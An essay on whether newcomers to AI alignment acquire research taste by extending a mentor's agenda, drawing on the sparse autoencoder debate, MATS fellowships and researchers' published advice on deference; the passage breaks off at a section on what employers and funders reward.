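# Apprenticeship as a route to research taste in AI alignment

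## What research taste is, and what it means to extend an agenda

Research taste is the judgement that guides a researcher's open-ended decisions, such as which problem to work on, which experiment to run next and when to give up. The term is common in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to keep them from causing harm as they grow more capable. Newcomers to alignment commonly learn through apprenticeship, working on real problems beside an experienced researcher who corrects them as they go. Their first project usually comes out of that researcher's own research. Alignment researchers disagree about whether apprenticeship is a good way to acquire taste, and in particular whether someone who learned the field through a mentor's questions can later judge those questions.

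### Two definitions

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. His *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines research taste narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In one exercise for developing this ability, a junior researcher writes down a list of ideas, has a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and then discusses the ratings that still seem wrong after some thought. In another, readers look for ways their own community's taste may be mistaken, since advisors and collaborators influence taste so heavily.

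Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used the term more broadly in 2025 to cover every project decision that has no obvious right answer. These decisions include choosing the problem, telling an interesting anomaly from noise, designing an experiment that cleanly separates two hypotheses, and deciding which of many messy findings to report. Nanda also holds that taste is a fairly general skill, so improving in one part tends to help the rest.

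That last claim matters for apprenticeship because, if Nanda is right, a newcomer who spends a year designing experiments inside someone else's project is also slowly getting better at choosing projects. Olah's definition doesn't imply this. Most of the disagreement is about problem choice, the part of taste that Olah singled out. Few people doubt that a mentor can teach experimental design, where a result may come back the same day, but it can take months to recognize that a problem was badly chosen.

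### One agenda and three projects

A research agenda is a connected set of questions, methods and assumptions that guides the work of a researcher or team over years. Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a good example, because researchers have written with unusual frankness about what they hoped it would achieve and where it failed.

A language model turns text into activations, long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. A single number in such a list rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. An SAE is a small extra network that rewrites the list, treated as a vector x, using a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on. It assigns each direction a strength fᵢ, with most strengths at zero, and rebuilds the vector as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where b is a constant. In the classic version, training minimises

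‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction, called a latent, and try to name the concept it stands for.

Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), who work with Nanda at DeepMind, spelled out the hope behind this work, which is that the latents capture some canonical set of true concepts inside the model. Researchers who accept that premise can look for better training methods, which might recover concepts missing from the dictionary or separate ones that are tangled together. They can measure progress by whether reconstruction becomes more accurate with the same number of active latents. An agenda's framing is made up of assumptions like these, which determine what counts as the problem,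 as a good question and as progress.

Suppose a newcomer joins a team with this agenda. The team trained its SAEs on ordinary text, and the mentor suspects that they miss concepts peculiar to chat. The mentor asks the newcomer to retrain them on real model conversations and test whether they get better at picking out harmful requests. When Smith and colleagues made this comparison, retraining helped, but the SAEs still did worse than a dense probe, a simple classifier that reads the raw activations. The newcomer has real decisions to make, such as whether to adapt the old SAEs or train new ones from scratch, but the project is execution because the mentor chose the question.

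Now suppose the newcomer notices latents that are active on a large share of all text and that nobody can describe clearly, and proposes a new training penalty to discourage them. The DeepMind team tried this and published it as a proof of concept. A reader objected that these latents might reflect real structure in the model, in which case splitting them up could raise the interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from what the model computes. A team member replied that this was quite plausible. Seeing that danger in advance takes some taste, and proposing the penalty also involves some choice of problem. But the list of faults worth fixing and the scores that would count as success both came from the agenda. This follow-up and the assigned project both count as extending an agenda, because their questions come from the senior researcher's work or follow directly from it.

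A project can also question an agenda's premise, as Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels did under Nanda at MATS, a fellowship programme for new alignment researchers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improve on simpler methods at probing, a task that people outside the agenda already care about. Probing means training a classifier to read some fact off a model's activations. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they gathered 113 datasets and, for each, picked the best of several standard classifiers on validation data. They then added SAE-based classifiers to the pool, picked again, and measured the change in accuracy on fresh test data. They also tried harder conditions that should have favoured SAEs, with very little data, lopsided classes, wrong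 labels or a shifted test set. The SAEs gave no advantage in any of these conditions.

Several promising results did not hold up. When Kantamneni and Engels let the SAE method combine information from a whole text, its win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once they gave the baseline the same ability. Newer SAE designs reconstructed activations better than older ones but did not probe significantly better, which is awkward for an agenda that had judged SAEs by reconstruction. Kantamneni and Engels admitted that they had badly wanted SAEs to win.

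This may not be the independent project of the three, even though it looks like it. Kantamneni and Engels do not record whose idea it was, and Nanda suggested the check that undid one of their early successes. A mentor can assign a project that attacks the mentor's own premise, and the newcomer who takes it on is still executing the mentor's idea. Whether the choice was independent depends on who picked the problem and why. A researcher with independent judgement can choose problems well for their own reasons, including when the mentor disagrees.

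### A field without settled standards

Senior researchers agreed little about what such results meant. Smith and colleagues had run their own test, training classifiers to detect harmful intent and then trying them on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) that were not in the training data. SAE-based classifiers again did worse than simple ones. In March 2025 the team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority, but acknowledged that others might still do valuable work on it.

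Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed the reading of the experiment. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better, so the failure was evidence against a broader hope for interpretability and only weak evidence about SAEs in particular. Nanda answered that no single experiment had changed his mind. Attempts at several practical tasks had failed, flaws in SAEs kept surfacing, and the few successes looked contrived. He also said that his own team disagreed about how much weight to give this experiment.

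*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared properly trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with versions that had parts fixed at random values. The partly random SAEs did nearly as well on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for probing. Either the trained SAEs had learned little of substance or the tests failed to measure what they had learned. Researchers are still working on the SAE agenda. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new SAE variant from the company's fellowship for newcomers.

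Researchers call a field pre-paradigmatic, an idea that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, when its members do not yet agree on its basic problems, methods and standards. Nanda applies the word to his own branch of interpretability, where a newcomer cannot just memorise a standard method and apply it. A student who absorbs a supervisor's framing in such a field gets one position among several, which the supervisor may soon abandon, whereas in a settled science that framing would mostly match what the rest of the field believes. Nanda later described his team's change of course in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and by 2026 he was offering MATS fellows a stream that left the choice of method open and included work that does not examine the model's internals. Fellows who arrived two years apart would have learned rather different things about what was worth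 working on.

### How a mentor-led fellowship works

Much of this apprenticeship takes place in mentor-led fellowships, where each newcomer spends some months working with a senior researcher on that person's agenda. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) runs one in Berkeley and London. It had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025. On its *Summer 2026* page, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest cohort up to then. It also moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. The autumn cohort finished on 4 December, and the next starts on 19 January 2027.

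Applicants first pick one or more of seven broad tracks, including empirical research, theory and policy. Those who advance apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda. Mentors review the applications to their own streams, often hold interviews, and rank the people they would like to work with. MATS bases its offers on both mentors' and applicants' rankings. On the Empirical track, it also uses standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill, so it selects partly for the taste that an apprenticeship is supposed to develop.

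The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps them plan and solve problems that are holding up their work. According to *Applying to MATS*, most fellows agree on their project's scope with their mentor in the early weeks. They usually submit a research plan partway through and present their work at a closing symposium. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS reports that more than 80% of applicants receive one. In its call for the summer 2025 programme, MATS (2025) expected fellows to work with high autonomy by that stage.

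How much practice a MATS fellow gets at choosing problems depends heavily on the mentor. One mentor on the Empirical track warns applicants that "you should not expect to work on your own research idea during MATS". Another on the same track offers about five projects and will consider a fellow's own proposal if it is promising and close to the mentor's interests. In the Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page describes a biosecurity mentor who gives fellows wide latitude to pick a project, provided the mentor agrees. Fellows in the same cohort can therefore leave with very different amounts of practice at choosing problems, which makes MATS's alumni surveys harder to interpret.

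MATS interviewed 31 people across AI safety in 2024 and distinguished two kinds of researcher it hopes to produce, Iterators and Connectors. Iterators are strong experimenters who work in quick cycles, usually within an existing agenda. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who tie theory to experiment, and new agendas tend to come from them. MATS used a separate term, Amplifiers, for people who are best at managing and communicating. Most organisations MATS spoke to wanted Iterators, and small ones often already had a Connector as their founder.

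The categories overlap. MATS counted both Olah and Nanda as Iterators, although each has done a good deal to decide what other people in interpretability work on, and it thought that Iterators with enough experience often do well in roles meant for Connectors. Extending an agenda is plainly good practice for an Iterator. It is much less clear whether it also prepares someone to originate an agenda, or to recognise when an existing one is no longer worth the effort.

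People disagree about whether a newcomer who wants to choose problems well should begin by extending a senior researcher's agenda. Many alignment researchers say yes, because they think taste develops through hands-on work that a good researcher corrects. Olah likewise advised people who lacked research knowledge to help with someone else's project. Others say the newcomer mainly learns deference, adopting conclusions because the mentor holds them, without checking the reasons. Sergey Gorbunov, in a reply that Olah reprinted, told graduate students not to listen to their advisors. A middle view is that newcomers should extend an agenda for a limited time, practise choosing problems while they do it, and then move on to their own questions. Olah similarly suggested that students at odds with their group could temporarily adopt its interests and exercise good taste within them.

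## The case for extending a senior researcher's agenda first

The main argument for starting inside someone else's agenda is that feedback comes faster and more often. People improve their judgement by making decisions and seeing how they turn out. Someone who chooses research problems alone sees this only a few times a year, whereas an experienced researcher can often tell within minutes that an idea is unlikely to work. A newcomer on that researcher's agenda hears many such opinions, and the researcher has a reason to pay attention to the newcomer's ideas.

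### Learning from a mentor's verdicts

Nanda set out this argument in detail in 2025. He compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network in training, which starts with poor guesses and improves as it sees examples. Experiments give feedback within minutes or days, but it may take months to learn whether a problem was well chosen and years to learn whether a strategic direction was. Nanda therefore expects newcomers to get good at running experiments well before they get good at choosing problems. He thinks it is normal for them to rely heavily on a mentor or an established direction in the meantime.

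The few outcomes a researcher does see are hard to learn from. A project may fail because of a poor question, poor execution or bad luck, and Nanda tells people to work out which. He likens learning from one's own projects to slow reinforcement learning, in which an AI system receives a reward after a series of actions and has to discover which of them earned it. Learning from a mentor's verdicts is closer to supervised learning, in which every training example is labelled with the right answer. The mentor can comment on a single decision before months of other decisions obscure its effect.

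Nanda wants newcomers to learn more from a mentor's answer than a yes or a no. Before asking which of two experiments to run, or whether a result is interesting, they should predict the mentor's answer and reasoning. If the mentor answers differently, they should look for the fact or rule of thumb they lacked. They should also paraphrase the mentor's reasoning, several times if necessary, and ask what they are missing. Nanda counts this paraphrasing among his most effective ways of learning from people.

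Suppose the newcomer who wanted a new training penalty for SAEs had tried this. They predict that the mentor will like the idea because it should raise the interpretability scores. The mentor is doubtful because the scores could improve while the SAE gets worse, which is also why the reader objected to DeepMind's version. If the newcomer can restate that reason, rather than just remember that the mentor was doubtful, they can check for the same problem in any later proposal.

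Apprentices can't paraphrase an argument without engaging with it, which partly answers the charge that they merely defer. But a mentor's confirmation that a newcomer has understood the argument doesn't show that the argument is sound.

Papers are another source of examples, and Nanda suggests guessing their methods and results before looking. They are a skewed sample because researchers mostly publish what worked. Beginners also often assume that everything in a paper was done for a good reason. Mentors can correct that, and they can tell a newcomer who is too confident in an idea. In Nanda's experience, people generally become confident long before their intuitions are correct. He often mentors people who start out too attached to flawed ideas, and finds that seeing a few of those ideas fail helps them a lot.

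### Two projects a year against five ideas a week

Olah had made much the same diagnosis four years earlier. In *Research Taste Exercises* he described the basic difficulty as the effort it takes to test an idea, which leaves a researcher with only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. His exercises use proxies that take less effort than carrying out the ideas, such as a mentor's ratings. He hoped these would give people orders of magnitude more feedback, though it would be noisier.

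To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a newcomer finishes two projects a year and a mentor rates five of their ideas every week for 50 weeks. The newcomer would get 250 ratings that year but only two project outcomes. In a 12-week fellowship, they would get 60 ratings and be about halfway through one project.

A newcomer learns less from a rating than from a project. Many of the 250 ideas will resemble one another, a bare number gives little explanation, and finishing a project teaches plenty besides whether the question was good. But even if it takes 25 ratings to learn as much about problem choice as one project teaches, the newcomer learns as much from the year's ratings as from ten projects, five times as many as they completed. They would learn less from the ratings than from their two projects only if it took more than 125 ratings to match one project. The newcomer can also do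 both, and a project under way should make the next list of ideas better.

The ratings do take some of the mentor's time. One former MATS fellow, who had interviewed Nanda and other researchers about research skill, estimated that a mentor could give detailed feedback on ten ideas in an hour. At that rate, five ideas take half an hour, which is half of the weekly meeting that a MATS fellow can count on. The same fellow estimated that a mentor's feedback comes about 7,000 times faster than feedback from a large experiment, comparing six minutes of conversation with a month spent setting up and running the experiment. That estimate counts every hour in the month. Counting only 160 working hours reduces it to 1,600, which is still a very large gain, though it measures only how fast the feedback comes.

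Even a modest improvement in judgement can be worth this effort, because research involves many choices in a row. The former fellow gave the example of a four-step proof. Someone who picks the right move 60% of the time at each step completes the proof on about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). Someone who picks correctly 80% of the time succeeds on about 41% (0.8⁴), more than three times as often. The fellow also inferred that mentoring should be most valuable where the work itself provides the worst feedback. Alignment would then badly need mentoring, since researchers can't yet observe whether today's work makes much more capable systems safer.

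### Why join the mentor's agenda

A newcomer could collect all those ratings while working on a project of their own, so the case for joining the mentor's agenda needs another argument. Olah supplied part of one with what he called research intimacy, the familiarity that comes from doing research in an area. He thought it was a trap to look for the perfect problem or a brilliant insight before starting, because taste can't develop without doing research. He advised helping with someone else's project instead, since the helper learns a lot without a long commitment or the stress of leading. He also accepted short projects of one's own, so on his account doing real research matters more than whose question it is.

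Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave similar advice in *AGI safety career advice* (2023). He thought that senior researchers with intuitions from hands-on work might be able to step back and think mainly about high-level solutions, but that junior researchers who tried this would predictably drift away from useful work. He added that people from physics and mathematics overestimate how much theory they need before starting deep learning research, and that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin.

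A second reason is that mentors have little time. Toby Shevlane, who was finishing a PhD in AI governance, pointed out in 2021 that telling a junior person what to work on takes a lot of a senior one's time, and that the senior person may not want to give a good idea to somebody who might execute it badly. Shevlane therefore considered a respected researcher's offer to supervise a particular project a very strong reason to do it. In return, newcomers can offer time and a willingness to do tedious work. Shevlane himself interviewed about 40 AI researchers for his PhD, and people came to see him as an expert on some of the topics.

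Extending an existing agenda may also be worth doing for its own sake. One researcher who favours this approach argued that some agendas are promising but short of people, so someone quick and capable could double the amount of good work on one. He added that anyone who doesn't find the existing agendas promising should take a different approach.

### Are newcomers' own ideas bad?

Shevlane based his advice on an estimate that 80 to 100% of an early-stage researcher's project ideas are bad. By a project idea he meant a topic together with an initial framing and some promising arguments or results. A bad one seems great at the time and baffling a few years later. He told newcomers to write down at least ten ideas and have someone senior pick the best few, and to look for existing lines of inquiry to extend. He thought most beginners know too little to find something that everyone else has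 missed, though they may be tempted to try.

Shevlane's own most successful paper began with a casual remark in a meeting. He had noticed that AI researchers were borrowing an argument from computer security, where people often say that publishing a flaw helps others fix it, and he doubted that it applied to the misuse of AI models. One colleague called the point original. Allan Dafoe, a senior researcher, was enthusiastic, and he and Shevlane wrote the paper together. Shevlane said that two years later he could explain why the idea was good much better than he could at the time. With more experience, he also went ahead with an idea that had met a lukewarm response, and readers liked it more once they saw a draft.

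Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that young researchers vary, and that some have great ideas they should pursue without adjusting much to their seniors' taste. He thought Shevlane's approach suited a pre-paradigmatic field less well than AI governance, where senior people had already divided the problems into parts they could hand out. He also saw much of the advice as a recipe for getting senior researchers' attention. That last objection bears on Shevlane's example, because the people who liked the idea early on belonged to the community whose reception later made the paper a success.

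Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who did his PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with Shevlane. He guessed that more than 95% of incoming PhD students in AI at Berkeley have bad ideas, in Shevlane's sense of the phrase. That figure is a share of students, whereas Shevlane's 80 to 100% was a share of one person's ideas. Shah also predicted that, if surveyed, over 80% of people who had completed that PhD would call their initial ideas significantly worse than their later ones.

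Another commenter asked how the first figure would change if better researchers counted for more. Shah thought it would still be above 50% and probably above 80%, though he said he didn't have enough data. Kulveit, by contrast, estimated that about 20% of the students at ESPR, a selective summer programme, had generally good ideas while still in high school or their first year of college. All these numbers are personal impressions, and the two men may have had different standards for a good idea.

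Shah's explanation is more useful than his percentages. He thought junior researchers often have bad ideas because they don't know the existing work, have misunderstood what the field is trying to achieve, or lack the intuitions that come from hands-on experience. Even a clever person can't easily fill these gaps by reasoning alone, but a year or two of working on someone else's agenda could fill all three.

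Kulveit replied that this was the wrong question for the imaginary survey, because graduates could think poorly of their early ideas and still wish they had spent more time on them. A better question, Kulveit said, would be whether they should have spent more time on problems from senior people and less on their own. Shah agreed that this was closer to the right question, but he expected the answers to be hard to interpret. Many students defer too much throughout a PhD, he said, and could rightly regret it even if the advice for beginners is right. He still predicted that few would say their first-year ideas were good and that they should have ignored their advisor.

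The advice Shah defended, as he summed it up in the discussion, was to defer for about three years and then trust one's own intuitions. In his *FAQ* (2021) for alignment researchers, he had told junior people that they should generally defer to their advisor when choosing projects and rely more on their own convictions as time passes. He had very rarely seen a first-year student's research intuitions beat a professor's, but had seen it more often from the fourth year onwards. He didn't want researchers to stay deferential, because advancing knowledge requires a detailed view of one's own, which may well go against expert consensus.

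A commenter noticed that one of Shah's examples seemed to contradict him. In the example, Bob wants to enter alignment and asks an expert, Alice, what to work on. She suggests robustness, which means making neural networks behave reliably in unusual conditions. Bob thinks it over and prefers impact regularisation, which penalises an AI system for large side effects, and Shah thought Bob should choose that. Shah explained that Alice had only about five minutes for Bob, while Shevlane had in mind senior people who together give hours of feedback. Shah would not advise anyone to take a project idea from a senior researcher and then work on it alone. His case for deference therefore applies to a close apprenticeship, not to following an eminent person's list of open problems.

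Kulveit worried that three years is also long enough for someone to lose a good question and learn to prefer the ones senior people already study. Shah accepted that this sometimes happens, but he would still bet strongly against any particular junior researcher having better intuitions than the experts, so he thought the advice was good on balance.

### What newcomers learn from one another

A newcomer who doesn't learn from experienced people will probably learn from other newcomers, as a commenter argued in 2023 when defending deference in a reply to Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) had responded to critics who feared that programmes like his would fill the field with naive or overly deferential people. Fellows at the time heard the slogan "download but don't defer" about their mentors' views. Their research plans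 had to state which danger from AI they were addressing and how the project would help. Several had changed mentors when their interests diverged. Kidd also noted that fellows had far more contact with each other than with their mentors, which he thought encouraged them to question assumptions.

The commenter saw a tension between the two fears. Naive views spread partly because inexperienced people rely on equally inexperienced peers to develop their skills and taste, so more deference is part of the solution. Anyone who believes that alignment is making progress should also expect the field to have more and more people worth learning from. The commenter wanted deference to be the default, at least at first, and hoped for more mentors willing to teach and not too worried about being deferred to.

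Kidd largely agreed about the need for mentors. He said MATS had generally not accepted people without one, because mentors' knowledge is extremely useful for producing strong, original researchers. He said the first danger was a field of overconfident novices who never learn what the experts know and repeat basic mistakes. MATS addressed this by selecting people who could learn from mentors. A second danger arises only once the first has been addressed, which is that everyone absorbs the mentors' views and nobody questions them. MATS tried to counter it with debate among peers. Neither side had data on whether time with peers sharpens newcomers' judgement or lowers their standards.

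### The assumption behind the argument

All of this assumes that a mentor's verdicts reflect the real value of ideas. The verdicts don't have to be very accurate, as long as the errors are random. Suppose a mentor's ratings of one kind of project typically miss the true value by 2 points in either direction. If the errors are independent, the average of 25 ratings will typically be off by only 0.4 points (2/√25), so a newcomer who hears enough of them learns roughly what that kind of project is worth. But if the mentor also overrates this kind of project by 1.5 points every time, the average stays about 1.5 points too high no matter how many ratings the newcomer hears, and the consistency makes the mistake more convincing.

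Christian Szegedy, a deep learning researcher whose reply Olah included in *Research Taste Exercises*, said that most of his mistakes came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms, and that most of his best work began as something everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas failed are less likely to be giving advice. He suspected that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

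Nanda describes experienced researchers' intuitions as often fantastic, though not flawless. But senior alignment researchers learned their taste from the same slow feedback that makes newcomers want a mentor, and it is unclear how accurate their verdicts are. The researcher who recommended under-staffed agendas told people to ignore his advice on choosing projects if they didn't like his research. That is sensible, but it requires newcomers to judge a mentor's research before they have the taste they hope to learn from the mentor.

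## The case that extending an agenda entrenches the mentor's framing

Critics of apprenticeship expect a mentor's errors to lean in the same direction, because the mentor's verdicts all rest on one framing. They expect the newcomer to absorb that framing along with the useful advice, and they think it is hard to abandon later. The mentor's concepts influence which questions occur to the newcomer, who also gets practice at answering questions that somebody else chose. The agenda becomes harder to leave as the newcomer builds up skills and papers within it, and employers and funders prefer people who work on existing agendas.

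### A programme without an agenda

Adam Shimi, who worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, designed a training programme around this argument in 2022. He thought that no existing approach to alignment looked like a full solution, so the field needed many more people trying different ones. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains why he thought other programmes wouldn't produce them. MATS and private mentoring relied on researchers who already had an approach, and newcomers absorbed those researchers' "ontological commitments", Shimi's term for assumptions about what the problem consists of. He argued that this early influence makes it hard to explore a very different approach later. He described MATS as an accelerated PhD and thought that AGI Safety Fundamentals, a popular introductory course, was full of Richard Ngo's assumptions.

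Shimi's alternative, Refine, ran for three months with five participants. He chose them more for unusual ideas than for knowledge of alignment. They spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how anyone could know that an alignment proposal works. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas and discussed each one's assumptions, strengths and failings with Shimi. If an idea could be improved, the participant pursued the questions raised by the discussion; otherwise, they wrote it up and started on another. Shimi was the only mentor, and he saw himself as a generalist who could find value and faults in almost any approach without steering people towards his own.

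Refine still depended on senior people's taste. Shimi chose the reading and helped decide which ideas to drop, and five established researchers agreed to judge the results. A participant could have adopted Shimi's assumptions about what good research looks like. The programme ended after one cohort, and *What I Learned Running Refine* announced that Conjecture had no plans to run another.

### Which questions come to mind

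When Shimi invited applications, he warned that knowing alignment concepts can help people get started but can also hamper their search for ideas by constraining "what makes sense". He quoted a juggler who advised looking for inspiration anywhere except among other jugglers. The juggler had taken one move from a ballet and another from a flock of geese, but people who copied the moves still couldn't invent their own.

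Suppose a newcomer learns interpretability as the search for a good dictionary of concepts. They will notice faults in the dictionary, and each fault will suggest another SAE project. They are less likely to ask whether the model's knowledge takes the form of a list of concepts at all, or whether a safety team could get what it needs without a dictionary. Those questions seldom come up in a week spent comparing reconstruction scores.

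Psychologists have measured a similar effect in chess players, called the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet asked players to find the quickest win in a position that offered two, a well-known pattern that took five moves and a less familiar mate in three. Even strong players who spotted the familiar pattern tended to miss the shorter win. Players of similar strength had little trouble finding it in an almost identical position where the familiar pattern no longer worked. With the familiar solution on the board, experts did about as well as players three standard deviations below them in skill.

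*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008) tracked chess players' eye movements. Players who had found a familiar win said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the win they already had. A newcomer who sincerely tries to question a mentor's assumptions could likewise keep relying on them without noticing.

Still, these players had minutes to solve a puzzle that definitely had a better answer, while a researcher has months in which experiments can fail and colleagues can object. The experiments also didn't test whether a year of practice in one style makes people worse at choosing problems later. The strongest players were the least susceptible, which is a point in favour of more training. But chess players become that strong through thousands of games with clear results, and alignment researchers have no equivalent. The experiments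 make it plausible that a mentor's framing narrows a newcomer's attention without the newcomer noticing, but they don't measure by how much.

A newcomer can also adopt a framing by deferring to others. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked for about a decade on what he considers the core problems of alignment, assumes that everyone who enters the field is already deferring on many important questions. He considers this normal and necessary, but he worries most about deference on background questions, because the answers determine what a person investigates. A researcher may check every result in a project and still have taken on trust that the project was worth doing.

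One problem with such borrowed opinions, listed in Benson-Tilsen's *Dangers of deference* (2022), is that they come without the detailed reasons behind them, so the borrower can't revise them properly when new evidence arrives. For example, when the DeepMind team gave SAEs lower priority in March 2025, Nanda could list the failures that had changed his mind. A fellow who had believed in SAEs only because the team did would have known that the team had changed course. But they couldn't have judged Marks's objection that the experiment provided little evidence about SAEs in particular, except by deferring to somebody else.

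Newcomers who defer to a mentor may also adopt beliefs the mentor doesn't hold, because they infer beliefs that would explain what the mentor does. If a mentor assigns experiments on a small, old model because the computing budget is tight, the newcomer may conclude that small, old models are the right ones to study. Nanda's advice to paraphrase the mentor's reasoning would correct this only if the newcomer thought to ask about the choice of model.

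A commenter on *Dangers of deference* thought that people who want to do frontier research should be especially reluctant to defer early on, because early deference can form habits of thought that are hard to override. This conflicts directly with Shah's advice to defer for about three years. The commenter suggested deferring about what is worth investigating instead of about the answer. When a trusted researcher holds a surprising view, the newcomer should investigate the same things and reach their own conclusion. This would suit apprenticeship quite well, provided the mentor allows time for the investigation.

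### Why it gets harder to leave

A newcomer may come to doubt an agenda and stay with it anyway. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah observes that researchers often start on a problem because of circumstances, without much thought, and then find it hard to move on because of sunk costs.

A MATS fellow's agenda depends partly on which mentor ranked them highly. Suppose that mentor works on sparse autoencoders. After 12 weeks the fellow has promising results and applies for an extension, which leads to a paper, and the paper gets them hired onto a team. Each step is sensible, but two years later their code, collaborators and reputation are all most useful for an agenda they joined before they could judge it.

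The two years already spent are gone whatever the researcher does next, so they shouldn't affect the decision. But skills that would be less useful elsewhere are a good reason to stay. If someone gets twice as much done on SAEs as they would on a new agenda, each unit of progress on the new agenda has to be worth more than twice as much to justify moving, at least until they catch up. So a researcher might correctly believe that another agenda is better and still be right to stay.

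The difficulty of leaving an agenda can damage taste because somebody who expects to stay regardless has little reason to examine the alternatives. Benson-Tilsen thinks that people often go for years without questioning assumptions, even when doing so would greatly change what they want to work on, and that by then they are too stuck in a research life built on those assumptions.

Olah's remedy is for researchers to set aside a week or two every year or two, list the most promising other directions, and ask which they would choose if they were starting from scratch. Two weeks every two years is only about 2% of a researcher's time. But the researcher has to compare the alternatives using the taste they acquired on the old agenda.

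The DeepMind team's change of course shows that people can leave an agenda they have invested heavily in. Leaving was probably easier for Nanda, who already had a reputation and a team, than it would be for someone whose only two papers are about SAEs. How easy it is also depends on what the apprentice has learned. Kantamneni and Engels learned to give a baseline every advantage they gave their own method, which is useful on any agenda, while knowing which settings to use when training an SAE is much less useful elsewhere.

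### Practice at answering questions

A fellow with an assigned project might make hundreds of decisions about data, baselines and analysis in 12 weeks, but none about which question to study. Nanda believes that taste carries over from experiments to problem choice. If it doesn't, the fellow will become a better experimenter without getting better at choosing problems.

The mentor's ratings of the newcomer's ideas and Nanda's exercise of predicting the mentor's answer are both supposed to fill this gap. In both, the newcomer does better by agreeing with the mentor, or at least by seeing why the mentor disagrees. A newcomer who could predict all of the mentor's judgments would have acquired the mentor's taste, including its mistakes. To do better than the mentor, they would have to learn from something else, such as the outcomes of projects, but those are scarce, which was the reason for relying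 on a mentor.

Newcomers who do propose their own questions may adjust them to please their mentor or group. Olah has met PhD students who try to contort their interests into something their advisor will accept. He thinks this produces good compromises instead of good ideas and deprives the students of a chance to develop taste. It can happen even in groups that officially let people work on anything, because it is hard to pursue a direction that no one else is enthusiastic about. For example, a student who wants to know whether chatbots manipulate their users might join an SAE group and propose to look for a manipulation latent. The project could turn out well, but the student wouldn't learn whether the original question was a good one.

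Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* reprints Gorbunov's advice to ignore one's advisors. Gorbunov wanted students to use graduate school for unconventional problems, because established researchers have their own agendas and ways of thinking. He described it as the only place where people can try and fail as often as they need to. He cheerfully admitted that students could use his advice as a reason to ignore it. Szegedy, who regretted listening to his mentors' criticisms, added that a research idea has to be either ahead of other people's or contrary to conventional wisdom. He thought the contrary kind takes less skill and more courage, which would make it a reasonable choice for a beginner.

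Olah's warning about survivorship bias applies to both of them. Suppose 100 students ignore their advisors and 5 do excellent work, while 100 others follow their advisors and 15 do. The 5 successful students who ignored their advisors could all truthfully say that doing so worked for them, even though students who followed their advisors succeeded three times as often. We therefore can't learn which group does better from the stories of successful people.

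Benson-Tilsen recommends an exercise that doesn't need an advisor's approval. The researcher proposes a design for a useful and safe AI system, then looks for the fundamental reason it can't work. He suggests breaking about five proposals at the start and returning to the exercise regularly, doing perhaps five or ten times as much of it as one otherwise would. Beginners should mainly use complete proposals, because people who work only on components don't learn to spot shell games, in which each part of a plan looks sound because it leaves the difficulty to another part.

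A newcomer who extends an agenda almost always works on one component of a larger plan. A better SAE, for instance, makes a powerful AI system safer only if someone can use a list of named concepts to judge reliably what the system will do. The SAE researcher can leave that step to whoever builds the monitoring system, who may in turn be counting on better SAEs. A fellow could look for gaps like this in their mentor's plan in an afternoon, and a good mentor would probably be pleased.

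Benson-Tilsen also wants mentors to keep their advice to very motivated newcomers firm but abstract. He compares this to a climbing coach who tells people to try more varied methods but not where to put a foot. He thinks this approach leaves newcomers the most room to find new ways of thinking, though it means giving up most of the quick, specific corrections that Nanda and Olah value.

### What employers and funders reward

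A newcomer who gets past all this and chooses an unusual problem still needs an income. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the field has come to select for people who work on easy problems. He compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

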